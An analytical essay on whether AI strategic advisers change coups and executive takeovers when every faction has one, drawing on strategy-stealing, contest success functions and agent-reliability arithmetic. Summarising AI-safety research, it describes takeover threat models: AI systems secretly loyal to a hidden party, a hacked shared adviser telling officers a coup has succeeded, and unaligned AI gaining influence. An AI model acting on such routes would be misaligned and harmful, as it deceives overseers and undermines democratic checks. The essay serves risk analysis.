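# When better strategic planning changes power struggles even though every side has it

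## Power struggles and the two ways in which skill can matter

A power struggle is a contest over who controls a state or another institution, such as a party, an army or a company. A faction is a group that acts together to gain control. Those who would stop it may include the sitting government, judges, rival officers, opposition parties and ordinary citizens. Skill has always affected how such contests end, and advanced AI systems may come to supply much of that skill. The obvious worry is that one faction will have a far better system than everyone else. Less obviously, better planning can matter even when every faction has an equally good system, if it lets somebody do something nobody could do before. Otherwise, the gains may cancel out, much as they do when two rival teams both hire better coaches.

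Niger had such a struggle in late August 2026, when young soldiers in the capital, Niamey, fought forces loyal to the military junta. Asadu (2026), in *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta*, reported gunfire from Friday night until late Saturday, mostly at the main airport, which houses an air base, and in the presidential palace district. Loyalist forces beat the soldiers back with help from Russian troops. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) calls the fighting the most significant challenge to General Abdourahamane Tchiani's regime since it came to power in 2023. However well the soldiers had planned, they also needed enough of the army to join them or stand aside, but too few troops did so.

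### Coups, takeovers and advisers

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a group inside or close to the state. Tchiani's junta came to power through one. Research needs a tighter definition, and many scholars use the one in Powell and Thyne (2011), *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. It counts an attempt only if it is illegal and open, comes from the military or other elites within the state, and aims to unseat the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the plotters who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. A revolt by Nepalese police over poor food rations was a mutiny, not a coup, because nobody challenged the prime minister. The press called the fighting in Niamey both a mutiny and a coup, and Powell and Thyne tentatively coded it as a coup attempt. Writers on AI tend to use "coup" more broadly,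 because they also worry about executives of AI companies, who hold no public office.

In an executive takeover, a leader who already holds office removes the checks on their power. Venezuela is the standard example. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, said that the country was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-20th century and that most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020. Leaders who take over this way fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists and change the law to move power into their own office, and there may be no single day on which the old order ends.

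Scholars use different names for power grabs by sitting leaders. In *Incumbent takeovers*, Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) found "executive aggrandizement" and "autogolpe" used for democracies and "personalization" for autocracies, with little agreement on what the terms cover. They propose "incumbent takeover" as a single term for all of these, from closing a parliament to getting round a term limit. Goldsmith (2024) separates out the sudden, illegal kind as "self-coups" and counts 147 of them between 1950 and 2022. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups from their data because the leader is the one making the attempt. The difference in pace matters more here than the labels. Opponents may have only hours to respond to a coup but have years to respond to a slow takeover, though they may spend most of that time disagreeing about whether anything is wrong.

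Strategic competence is the ability to predict people and events, make long plans, carry them out and adjust them. For example, a party leader might foresee in spring that a coalition partner will leave in autumn, spend the summer courting a replacement, and improve the offer when the first candidate refuses. A strategic adviser is an AI system that gives a faction this competence, either by advising it or by carrying out the plan. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives a fictional example in which the head of a US government AI project fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon. He asks an AI adviser that only he can use how to keep control of the technology.

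AI systems can already carry out long plans in some fields. By late 2026, AI agents working alone or in large teams were finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and writing computer-checked mathematical proofs. Davidson told Filan that he expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A political plan has to play out in a complicated society before anyone learns whether it was good.

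### The argument about exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025, is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. It starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers. Because these people can refuse to cooperate, power stays somewhat spread out. Davidson and his co-authors see three ways advanced AI could undo this. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey them alone. Somebody could build systems that appear to serve an institution but secretly serve someone else. Or a few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development. Of the three, only exclusive access depends on a difference in skill.

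The possible size of that difference comes from a short calculation. By one estimate that Davidson and colleagues use, the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10^23 operations per second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI needed as many operations as a brain to do the same work, the company could run somewhere between

10^23 / 10^17 = 10^6 and 10^23 / 10^13 = 10^10

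copies at once, or between a million and ten billion expert workers who never sleep. The range covers four orders of magnitude and depends on the "if", but even its lower end is a very large staff for one organisation.

A few people could end up controlling such a workforce. Rising training costs are reducing the number of companies at the frontier, and a government might merge the remaining projects on security grounds. Once AI can do AI research, a small lead in time could become a large lead in ability. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after full automation. Executives at the leading project might also keep the most dangerous abilities from their own staff while demanding unrestricted use for themselves. They would need fewer human researchers, so fewer people would be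 in a position to notice.

The report describes several ways a small group could use the advantage. A head of state could use it to win elections by wide margins, find gaps in the constitution, and remove checks on their power one at a time, with a plausible excuse for each. Other scenarios involve new weapons or hacking into the armed forces' automated systems. None of this requires control of a whole army. Sixty troops were enough to depose the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, because other forces did not step in. In the interview with Filan, Davidson explained such cases with the scholar Naunihal Singh's argument that soldiers rarely want to fight one another, so each tries to be on the winning side, and a minority can win if the others believe it already has.

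The case that strategy is dangerous by itself is weaker than the case that the whole package is. When Filan asked whether exclusive access alone would be enough for an executive takeover, Davidson found it "a lot less clear". He thought the obvious use of a brilliant private adviser would be to get loyal AI systems into the army and the ministries, turning a lead in planning into a lead in force. An appendix to the report adds that it is hard to say what superhuman ability in politics would amount to. In technology, one can picture it as a huge number of experts working very fast, but a thousand extra campaign managers add much less than a thousand extra engineers. The report supports this part of its argument only with reasoning and invented scenarios, since nobody has yet held such an advantage.

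*AI-Enabled Coups* only briefly discusses the opposite case, in which everyone has these capabilities. It argues that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because "different actors could keep each other in check". A good deal of practical advice depends on this claim. Davidson and colleagues recommend making strategic abilities public wherever possible, and otherwise giving them to many independent parties, including company boards, auditors, legislators from several parties, journalists and trusted foreign governments. Filan made the same point by asking why, when somebody uses powerful AI to do harm, others would not use it to stop them.

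The claim is plausible, but Davidson and colleagues offer little argument for it, and they note an exception in a footnote to their report. If AI became extremely persuasive, that ability might be destabilising even if everyone had it. Politics would then change even though nobody had an advantage over anyone else. It is unclear whether strategic competence has similar exceptions, and how serious they are.

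"Everyone has it" should also mean more than equal access to the same adviser. In another of the report's scenarios, most military officers rely on one AI adviser, and a handful of plotters hack it and have it tell all the officers that a coup has already succeeded. A fair test of the claim needs equally able advisers that each serve the faction using them.

### Chess and the ocean

In a chess match, only the difference between the players counts. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, has this built into its formula. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game (one point for a win, half for a draw) is

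E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a chess player rated 1,600 should score about 0.76 points per game against one rated 1,400. If both gain 1,000 points, they will play far better chess, but their expected scores will stay the same because the formula depends only on the difference between their ratings. The formula is slightly idealised, since strong players draw more of their games, but it fairly describes a contest in which equal improvement doesn't affect who wins.

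Crossing an ocean is different, because what matters is whether a boat can make the trip. Suppose that two villages on the same coast build boats, one with a range of 300 kilometres and the other with a range of 200, and that the nearest island is 1,000 kilometres away. Neither village can settle it. If both boats gain 900 kilometres of range, the gap between them is still 100 kilometres, but both can reach the island, and the history of that coast will go differently. The villages may still race each other there, and in that race the difference between them matters again.

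Relative advantage is the part of an outcome that depends on how one faction's competence compares with its rivals'. An absolute threshold is the level of competence at which an action becomes feasible, which depends on the difficulty of the task and not on the rivals' skill. Two pairs of terms from other fields sound similar. In trade theory, a country has an absolute advantage in a good if it can make the good with fewer resources than another country, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other goods to do so. In international relations, the debate over absolute and relative gains is about whether states care about how much they gain from cooperation or about gaining more than their partners.

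Power struggles contain both kinds of problem. When two party leaders compete for the support of the same undecided legislators, each gains mostly by understanding those legislators better than the other does, so equally good advisers may well leave their relative positions unchanged. Other problems depend more on how much work each side can do. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour would let whoever holds office use more of those powers. An opposition party with just as much AI labour would not have those powers, though it could use the labour for lawsuits and publicity.

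The comparison with the ocean is imperfect because much of the difficulty in politics comes from other people, who watch, object and organise, and who, unlike the ocean, would get better at this with AI help. A plan is hard to keep secret partly because many people have to know about it and partly because others are looking for it. Better planning may reduce the number of people who have to know, but it also helps those who are looking. The share of an obstacle that comes from the task itself, rather than from opponents, therefore has to be worked out case by case, and it may change as AI advisers improve.

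Equal gains for every faction also do not mean equal gains in every activity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment about speed. If every historical process accelerated by the same factor, the same events would happen sooner, but technology can speed up while human thought, discussion and institutional calendars do not. At ten times the pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a different and much riskier decision. Similarly, identical advisers could speed up one faction more than another if the first only has to carry out a plan its adviser has already prepared, while the second has to call a meeting.

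## The argument that equal gains cancel out

If every faction had the AI help that Davidson and colleagues fear a single person might monopolise, one might naturally conclude that none was better off than before. This conclusion requires four premises: the factions compete for a fixed prize, so one can gain only what another loses; each can copy any strategy that another uses; they all improve at the same time; and a faction's chance of success depends only on the ratio of its skill to its rivals'.

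A two-party presidential election comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. If one party's adviser works out that undecided voters care most about rents, the other party's adviser can work it out too, and both candidates will be talking about rents within days.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that two factions have skills a and b, and that the first wins with probability a/(a + b). If both become ten times as skilled, the probability becomes

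10a / (10a + 10b) = a / (a + b).

A faction with a skill of 3 wins 60% of the time against one with a skill of 2, and a faction with 30 also wins 60% of the time against one with 20.

Economists call such a formula a contest success function. They have usually chosen the ratio form when studying rent-seeking, in which firms and lobbies spend money to win favours from a government. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) places rent-seeking in a wider family of conflicts that includes election campaigns, lawsuits and battles, and points out that success may instead depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts. In a common version of the difference form, the first faction wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Skills of 3 and 2 then give it a 73% chance, and a tenfold gain on both sides, to 30 and 20, raises that to more than 99.99%.

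Mathematics alone does not settle which form is right, since *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives each from its own set of axioms. The difference form, 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), equals e^a/(e^a + e^b), which is the ratio form with skill measured on a different scale. Gains cancel in the ratio form when both sides multiply their skill by the same number, and in the difference form when both add the same number. Since nobody has a unit for strategic competence, someone who calls two gains "equal" may be assuming, without saying so, the scale on which they cancel.

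Equal gains may also fail to cancel out when one side has a head start. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, gives axioms for such contests. Suppose that a government and its challengers each have a skill of 1, and that holding office adds 2 to the government's strength. If each side's chance of winning is its share of the total, the government wins with probability 3/4. If both sides become ten times as skilled and the advantage from office stays the same, the government's chance falls to 12/22, or about 55%. The result would be different if skill also increased the advantage from office. Models of attack and defence include other cases in which equal growth favours one side.

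### Strategy-stealing

The most developed related argument is about AI systems whose goals differ from people's, called unaligned AI. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. He argues that humans can expect to end up with at least 99% in the long run if, for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. This condition is the strategy-stealing assumption. The influence has to be "flexible", meaning that people can decide later what to use it for, because they do not yet know what they want in the long run.

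The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. The first player could do this without having to watch and imitate an opponent. In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano explained that he meant the same for AI, with one system matching another by using the same procedure to search for a strategy. Two factions with equally good advisers could therefore arrive at equally good plans without seeing each other's, so keeping a plan secret does not by itself make the assumption false.

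In the same discussion, Wei Dai, a computer engineer whom Christiano credits with two of the failures on his list, objected that an AI system working for people may have to reject strategies they cannot understand. Human factions with identical advisers could likewise differ in which strategies they accept. For example, a party whose committee insists on understanding every step will turn down plans that a general would approve without studying them.

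### Taylor's theorem

Christiano's example builds on a result in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Taylor considers a game in which each player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to one. They may depend on a fact that no player knows. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Taylor proves that a coalition containing at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can get an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k if it knows the other players' policies.

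In the case of 1% and 99%, k = 100. The small coalition follows any policy it likes, perhaps a random one. The large coalition divides itself into 99 groups, each as big as its opponent, and each group independently follows the opponent's policy. All 100 groups are then the same size and behave the same way, so by symmetry each expects a share of 1/100, and the large coalition expects 99/100. The 99 groups do not have to coordinate, which makes the result more robust, because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the other way round.

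The guarantee applies only to majorities. Taylor also describes a game in which players choose one of k options and those who pick the most popular option split the prize. A majority can choose an option at random and all pick it, leaving everyone else a 1/k chance of guessing right. With a thousand options, the minority expects at most a thousandth of the prize, however clever it is. Coups are somewhat similar, since soldiers try to end up on whichever side the others are joining.

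Even a majority may get less than its proportional share. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that some coalitions with nearly two-thirds of the players can get no more than half the prize. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, and those who chose the rarer colour split the prize. If two allies pick different colours, the other three do best by splitting two to one. The rarer colour then has one player from each side, so three-fifths of the players get half the prize, even if all five are perfect strategists.

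### From unaligned AI to human factions

Christiano was writing about humans and unaligned AI, so applying his assumption to rival human factions extends it. In some respects it fits them better. He lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and he considers the most important to be that people may not manage to build AI that works for them, in which case building very capable AI is a good strategy only for the AI. That problem disappears if each faction has an adviser that really serves it. He also lists the fact that humans are easier to kill than machines, but this doesn't favor any one faction, since they all consist of humans.

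In other respects, the assumption fits factions less well. It works best for gathering general resources such as money, because one side can run the same business as the other and pay the profits into a different account. Factions often hold different kinds of power. For example, a general cannot copy a president's power to dismiss him by dismissing the president. Taylor noticed a version of this problem. In the real world, the best action depends on the actor's position, so a coalition would have to copy its rival's way of turning a position into resources, and Taylor did not find it obvious how to do that.

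The size of a group also affects how much it gains from a strategy. A leader who gives jobs to people who share the leader's values can build a large following if those values are common. A leader with unusual values can follow the same policy but gain much less. Christiano concludes that a majority can steal strategies from a minority, but not the reverse.

### Who has influence, and what anyone can do with it

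In his post, Christiano writes that, crudely, the long-term outcome depends on how much influence different preferences have and on which outcomes anyone can realise. The cancellation argument addresses only influence. It gives a reason to think that a shared improvement will not shift power from one faction to another, but no reason to think that the outcomes they can achieve will stay the same.

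Suppose one party in a country has 60% of the power and another has 40%, and the courts and an independent army stop either from taking the rest. Both parties then get advisers good enough to find a way round the courts and the army. One party will now take everything, with a 60% chance that it is the first and a 40% chance that it is the second. Each party's expected share of power is unchanged, so the gains have cancelled out, but one party will lose everything it had. Taylor's theorem would not rule this out, because it concerns expected shares. An expected share of 99% can mean a certain 99% of the prize, or a 99% chance of all of it and a 1% chance of nothing.

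Christiano sets aside the question of what people can realise because he is thinking about the use of resources across the universe over billions of years. What is possible on that scale depends mostly on facts about distant stars. Human decisions now might bring space settlement forward or delay it by decades, which hardly matters by comparison. This reasoning does not apply to a struggle for control of one country in the next ten years, where much depends on the feasible set, meaning all the actions a faction could carry out with a reasonable chance of success. For example, whether a president can close parliament and have the police obey depends on people and institutions, and better planning might change it.

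### Strategies that a rival cannot copy

Christiano gives the example of a parliament with obscure rules, in which somebody can make a manoeuvre that favours one set of values and that the other side cannot imitate. Suppose three equal blocs have to choose a prime minister from Adams, Brown and Clark. Majorities prefer Adams to Brown, Brown to Clark, and Clark to Adams. The speaker decides which two candidates face each other first, and the winner faces the third.

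If members simply vote for the candidate they like better, a speaker who wants Adams should put Brown against Clark first. Brown wins and then loses to Adams. This order fails if every bloc has a good adviser and thinks ahead, because members can see that choosing Brown would lead to Adams winning, and a majority prefers Clark to Adams. The speaker should then start with Adams against Clark. Members know that Clark would lose to Brown in the next round and that Adams would beat Brown, so the first vote is in effect between Adams and Brown, and Adams wins. Better planning by everyone changes the order the speaker should use, but Adams still wins because nobody else sets the agenda. With thousands of pages of rules, the shared improvement might matter a great deal, since the speaker might never have found the manoeuvre without an adviser. Christiano's remedy is for groups to keep the option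 of replacing a parliament whose rules favour one side, though he is unsure that even this would be enough.

Threats are another problem for this argument. If 1% of people are willing to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% cannot usefully make the same threat, because they would be threatening to destroy most of what they want. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this is, but he can imagine it being "a big deal". A faction in a power struggle could make a smaller threat of this kind, such as to start a civil war unless it stays in office.

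Christiano worries less about recklessness, where people who do not mind a disaster can take risks that cautious people will not. He thinks human extinction is more likely to come from someone trying to kill everyone than from an accident. This reasoning is less reassuring about civil wars, which can start without anyone wanting one. A president who expects to go to prison after leaving office may accept a risk of war that an opposition leader would refuse.

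Both threats and recklessness depend on the possibility that everyone loses, which Taylor's theorem excludes by making the shares add up to one. On this basis, Wei Dai objected more broadly in 2026 that the real game is not zero-sum, so the theorem does not apply to it. Dai's example is a small game that can be described as a constitutional crisis between two parties. Each party values its own victory at 3 and a ruinous conflict at 0. Party A values a victory for B at 2, but B values a victory for A at 0. A moves first and can gamble, wait or concede. A gamble has a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of ruin. If A waits, B has the same three choices, and if both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning.

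B will gamble if given the chance, because gambling is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and the alternative is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can foresee this. Gambling is worth 1.8 to A, waiting for B to gamble is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and conceding is worth 2, so A concedes. Both sides could gamble on the same terms, but only A has a better option, because a victory for B is worth 2 to A, while a victory for A is worth nothing to B.

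The cautious side can even do worse here when both sides are competent. If neither could work out the odds, both might wait, and A's average result would be 2.5. When both can calculate, A gets 2 and B gets 3. This matters less in an election whose result both parties will accept, because the prize is close to fixed. A coup that might split the army is much more like Dai's game.

Some groups also cooperate more easily than others. Christiano imagines AI systems with simple, explicit goals forming one efficient coalition while humans fail to form 99 coalitions that can match it. He expects reasonable solutions to exist, such as dividing the gains fairly, holding a lottery for control, or letting a trusted party overrule some uses of the resources. These arrangements work better when members want similar things or trust one another, and many opposition movements cannot count on either. An army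 already has a chain of command, but opposition parties may spend a month arguing over who should lead them, even with excellent advisers.

Sides can differ in effort as well as coordination. If AI with 1% of the resources spends all of them on gaining influence while humans spend a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of the spending is 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%. A few officers who devote themselves to taking power have the same advantage over citizens with jobs and families. Christiano suggests that a majority might offset some of this advantage through taxes, and in a sense states already do this when they tax everyone to pay for police and courts.

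### An approximation, and what a threshold does to it

Christiano accepted from the start that strategy-stealing "isn't really true", but he considers it a good enough approximation to act on, as long as one then looks at the ways it could fail. He adds that a majority doesn't need to copy a minority, because it can stop the minority from doing harm. This second point applies well to power struggles, since a government can defeat a plot by arresting the plotters, without planning a coup of its own. But the majority has to notice the plot, agree on what to do and act in time, which the rest of Dahomey's army did not do in 1967.

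The premise that only the ratio of skills matters fails when success requires an absolute level of skill. Suppose that taking over a certain government requires a skill of 100, whatever skill anyone else has. Factions with skills of 30 and 20 cannot do it. If both become ten times as skilled, both can, though the ratio is still 3 to 2. The ratio may be a fair guide to who would win if both tried, but it doesn't show that a takeover has become possible.

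The premise about timing still holds, since both factions crossed the threshold at the same time. Whether the prize stays fixed depends on what the new action does. A takeover that ends elections makes holding office worth more, and a failed attempt that starts a war leaves less for everyone. Copying remains possible in Christiano's sense, because each adviser could find the same plan. But if the plan can work only once, finding it doesn't help the faction that acts second.

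## What an absolute threshold is, and why gradual gains can cross one suddenly

An action has an absolute threshold θ if a faction with strategic competence below θ would fail at it even unopposed, while a faction above θ could succeed. Suppose a government calls a snap election and gives parties a week to nominate candidates in all 500 districts. A new party has to find 500 willing people, check that each is eligible, and deliver 500 correct forms. If it would miss the deadline even with no rival interfering, it is below the threshold for contesting every district, no matter how skilled the other parties are.

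The threshold depends on the faction as well as the task, since a party with an office in every district needs much less competence to meet the same deadline than one without them. Many thresholds are too low to matter here because factions can already cross them. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, so better planning cannot make that kind of coup possible for the first time. The thresholds that matter are those that no faction can cross now but that a faction with a very good AI adviser could.

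The test for such a threshold is whether raising every side's competence equally would change what any side can do. The outcome may stay the same even if it does. If two new parties both get advisers that can prepare 500 nominations in an afternoon, both can contest every district, but they may split the vote just as they did in the 50 districts they could manage before. The outcome can also change when no one crosses a threshold. Under the difference form of the contest success function, a tenfold gain on both sides turned a 73% chance of winning into near certainty, although neither faction could do anything new.

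What counts as "equal" depends on the scale used, and asking which actions a party can carry out also avoids some of that problem. Whether a party can nominate 500 candidates in a week doesn't depend on the scale, because changing the scale would move the party's score and the threshold together.

The definition still doesn't specify what counts as a reasonable chance of success. A governing party with a safe majority might refuse any plan with less than a 90% chance, while a president who expects to go to prison might accept 10%. The same plan then becomes feasible for the president at a lower level of competence than for the party.

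### Similar ideas in writing on AI

Some milestones in the literature on AI risk measure a lead over somebody else, although they sound like absolute thresholds. In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, the LessWrong user benwr proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Such an agent would have to predict and persuade people and groups, build coalitions, and plan over years, which are roughly the skills that make up strategic competence. But the standard is what the best human groups can do, so it rises when those groups get better tools.

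A reader pointed out in the comments that if AI also strengthens humans, the milestone moves, and AI might never reach it however powerful it becomes. benwr replied that human strategic capacity changes anyway, and gave the example of crowdfunding, which suddenly made new kinds of coordination possible. The reader then suggested that keeping the milestone ahead of AI might be the most obvious way out of the danger. benwr agreed that this was possible in principle but had little hope for it, because strategy-stealing should make many human improvements available to AI systems too.

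Crowdfunding is a good example of an absolute threshold. Suppose a thousand people would each give $50 towards a clinic, but only if enough others did. A site that collects the pledges only once they reach a target lets them raise $50,000 without having to trust one another. Any group could use such a site, so it gave no group an advantage over the others, but it let all of them do something they couldn't do before. By benwr's standard, the invention only raised the level that AI has to reach.

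Another reader of the post imagined a small agent on a laptop with little money, and assumed that humanity would survive it. benwr answered that an agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to act on the scale of the most capable human groups. The reader agreed that a system with better strategy than humans and $10 billion could do a fair bit of damage. A threshold in competence therefore makes sense only for a given amount of money, staff and authority. For example, a party with ten members can't run 500 of them as candidates, however good its adviser is.

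In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough for one project to dominate the world, so two equal rivals cannot both have it. He also describes "superpowers", such as strategising and social manipulation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, an AI system has one of these only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. If everyone else improved as much as the AI, it would no longer have the superpower.

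Bostrom's "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" is absolute because it does not depend on a rival's abilities. A singleton is a political order that is well coordinated internally and has no outside opponents, and it is wise if it is patient and alert to risks that could end civilisation. A set of abilities exceeds the threshold if a wise singleton with them could settle and rebuild much of the reachable universe.

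He thinks the threshold is low enough that humanity today is above it, and that people with stone axes 20,000 years ago may have been too, though he admits that crediting them with this ability is somewhat odd. Neither they nor we are a singleton, so an ability to do something unopposed can go unused for a very long time. In a power struggle there is nearly always opposition, so being above θ shows only that a faction is competent enough to carry out the action if nobody opposes it.

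### How small gains add up

The human brain may be an example of gradual growth crossing a threshold. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their power over other animals. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, so more intelligence need not bring proportionately more power. This is a fair criticism of the idea that power rises in steady proportion to intelligence. But if there is a threshold, one would expect a long period of growth with little effect, followed by a small gain with a huge effect. A member of the reading group suggested that humans had just enough intelligence to develop ways of passing on knowledge, which then accumulated over generations.

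Long plans can produce the same pattern through simple arithmetic. If a plan has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability p^n. For a plan of 500 steps,

0.99^500 ≈ 0.7% and 0.999^500 ≈ 61%.

If two factions both improve from getting 99% of steps right to 99.9%, they are still equals, but a plan that needs 500 steps to go right changes from almost certain to fail to more likely than not to work. Suppose one faction is slightly worse and initially gets 1.2% of its steps wrong instead of 1%. When both factions cut their mistakes to a tenth, the weaker one's chance of success rises from about 0.2% to 55%. The better faction was nearly three times as likely to succeed before the improvement, but neither would have tried. Afterwards its advantage is small, and both might try.

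Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a plan can be. If the plan must succeed with probability s, its greatest length is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

By this formula, a task with an even chance of success can be 69 steps long at 99% reliability per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. The first improvement in reliability is 0.9 percentage points and the second is only 0.09, but each makes the possible length about ten times longer. People often cite the formula as a reason to expect AI to fail at long tasks, but Sinha and colleagues point out that it is also a reason to expect rapid progress once reliability is high.

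One experiment measured how well language models carry out a plan that somebody else has made. Each model had a list of five-letter words with a number attached to each. It received one word per turn and had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. When they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after 15 turns. Larger models went longer without a mistake, although a one-turn test would have shown hardly any difference between them. The task is much simpler than politics, but it shows how a small difference in reliability can go unnoticed until a task gets long.

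Economists know this arithmetic from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seals whose failure led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, a product's value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together. Ten tasks at 90% quality give about 35% of the full value, and ten at 95% give about 60%. Kremer used the model to explain why rich countries make more complicated products and why highly skilled people tend to work together. The model also implies that doing some tasks well adds little value if other people do theirs badly. If 20 of a plan's 500 steps depend on people who succeed at each step 95% of the time, the plan has at most a 36% chance of success, even if an AI adviser does the other 480 perfectly.

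In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that the same arithmetic roughly described AI agents. He used the research organisation METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in computing, and measured each task by how long it takes a human. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

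How suddenly a faction would appear to cross such a threshold depends on what one measures. For a 500-step plan's chance of success to rise from 10% to 90%, reliability per step has to rise only from 99.54% to 99.98%. But the number of mistakes has to fall by a factor of 22, and this factor is the same for a plan of any length. The METR results suggested that agents' failure rates were halving about every seven months. At that pace, the change from 10% to 90% would take about two and a half years. That is sudden compared with the life of a century-old constitution, but slow enough that somebody tracking mistakes could see it coming.

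### Plans that survive mistakes

Real plans rarely fail at the first mistake. If a candidate withdraws, the party can find another. Suppose that every step allows one independent second attempt. A faction that gets 99% of attempts right then fails at only one step in 10,000, and its 500-step plan has a 95% chance of success. For an even chance, it needs to get only 96.3% of attempts right, compared with 99.86% without second attempts. The threshold is lower but also steeper, because a fivefold reduction in mistakes now raises the plan's chance of success from 10% to 90%.

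Checking can carry this much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that moved 20 disks from one peg to another in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. It split the task into single moves and sampled answers for each one until one answer was ahead by a set number of votes. If each vote is right with probability q, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the right answer wins by m votes with probability

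1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^m).

If 99% of votes are right, a million-move task has about a one in three chance of finishing without an error when the winning answer must lead by three votes, and about a 99% chance when it must lead by four. But if only 40% of votes are right, voting makes the result worse, because the wrong answer usually wins. Under these assumptions, error correction has its own sharp threshold at q = 1/2, where q is the chance that a vote is right. With enough votes, an adviser just above the threshold becomes very reliable, but an adviser just below it is almost always wrong.

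Voting works best where an answer is easy to check or try again. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a theory of when cross-checking can reduce errors almost to zero, even in very deep tasks, but it assumes that the checks are sound and does not cover debates in which AI agents can be persuasive and wrong. Predicting whether a minister will resign is more like such a debate than like moving a disk. A faction also can't retry an approach to a general as freely as it can repeat a question to its adviser, because the general, and probably others, would learn what it wants.

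The evidence on how well AI agents recover is mixed. Ord has since corrected his model. Drawing on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded in February 2026 that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds. In the new model, if T is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, its chance at a task of length t is

0.5^((t/T)^k).

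The half-life model is the case where k = 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and the estimate for humans is 0.37. At ten times the length T, the chance of success is 0.1% when k = 1, about 6% when k = 0.6, and about 20% when k = 0.37.

Such a decline makes the threshold much less sharp. With k = 0.6, T must grow by a factor of about 170, instead of 22, to raise the chance of completing a given task from 10% to 90%. If T doubled every seven months, this would take more than four years. Very long plans become possible earlier than the half-life model suggests, but they become highly reliable later. Ord warns that the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time is "deeply uncertain", because two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

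Some of the softening may come from averaging. The Forethought paper notes that people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. They may have been correcting their mistakes. Or the stronger people may have kept succeeding on longer tasks after the weaker ones began to fail, which would make the group's success rate fall gradually even if each person's fell steeply. A country's threshold could likewise seem soft because its many factions reach it at different times.

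*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after an error. The two findings may be compatible, because Ord's failure rate applies only to attempts that have not yet failed, while an average over all steps includes attempts that went wrong early and then got worse. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also found that agents seldom noticed their first mistake, though its sample was fairly small.

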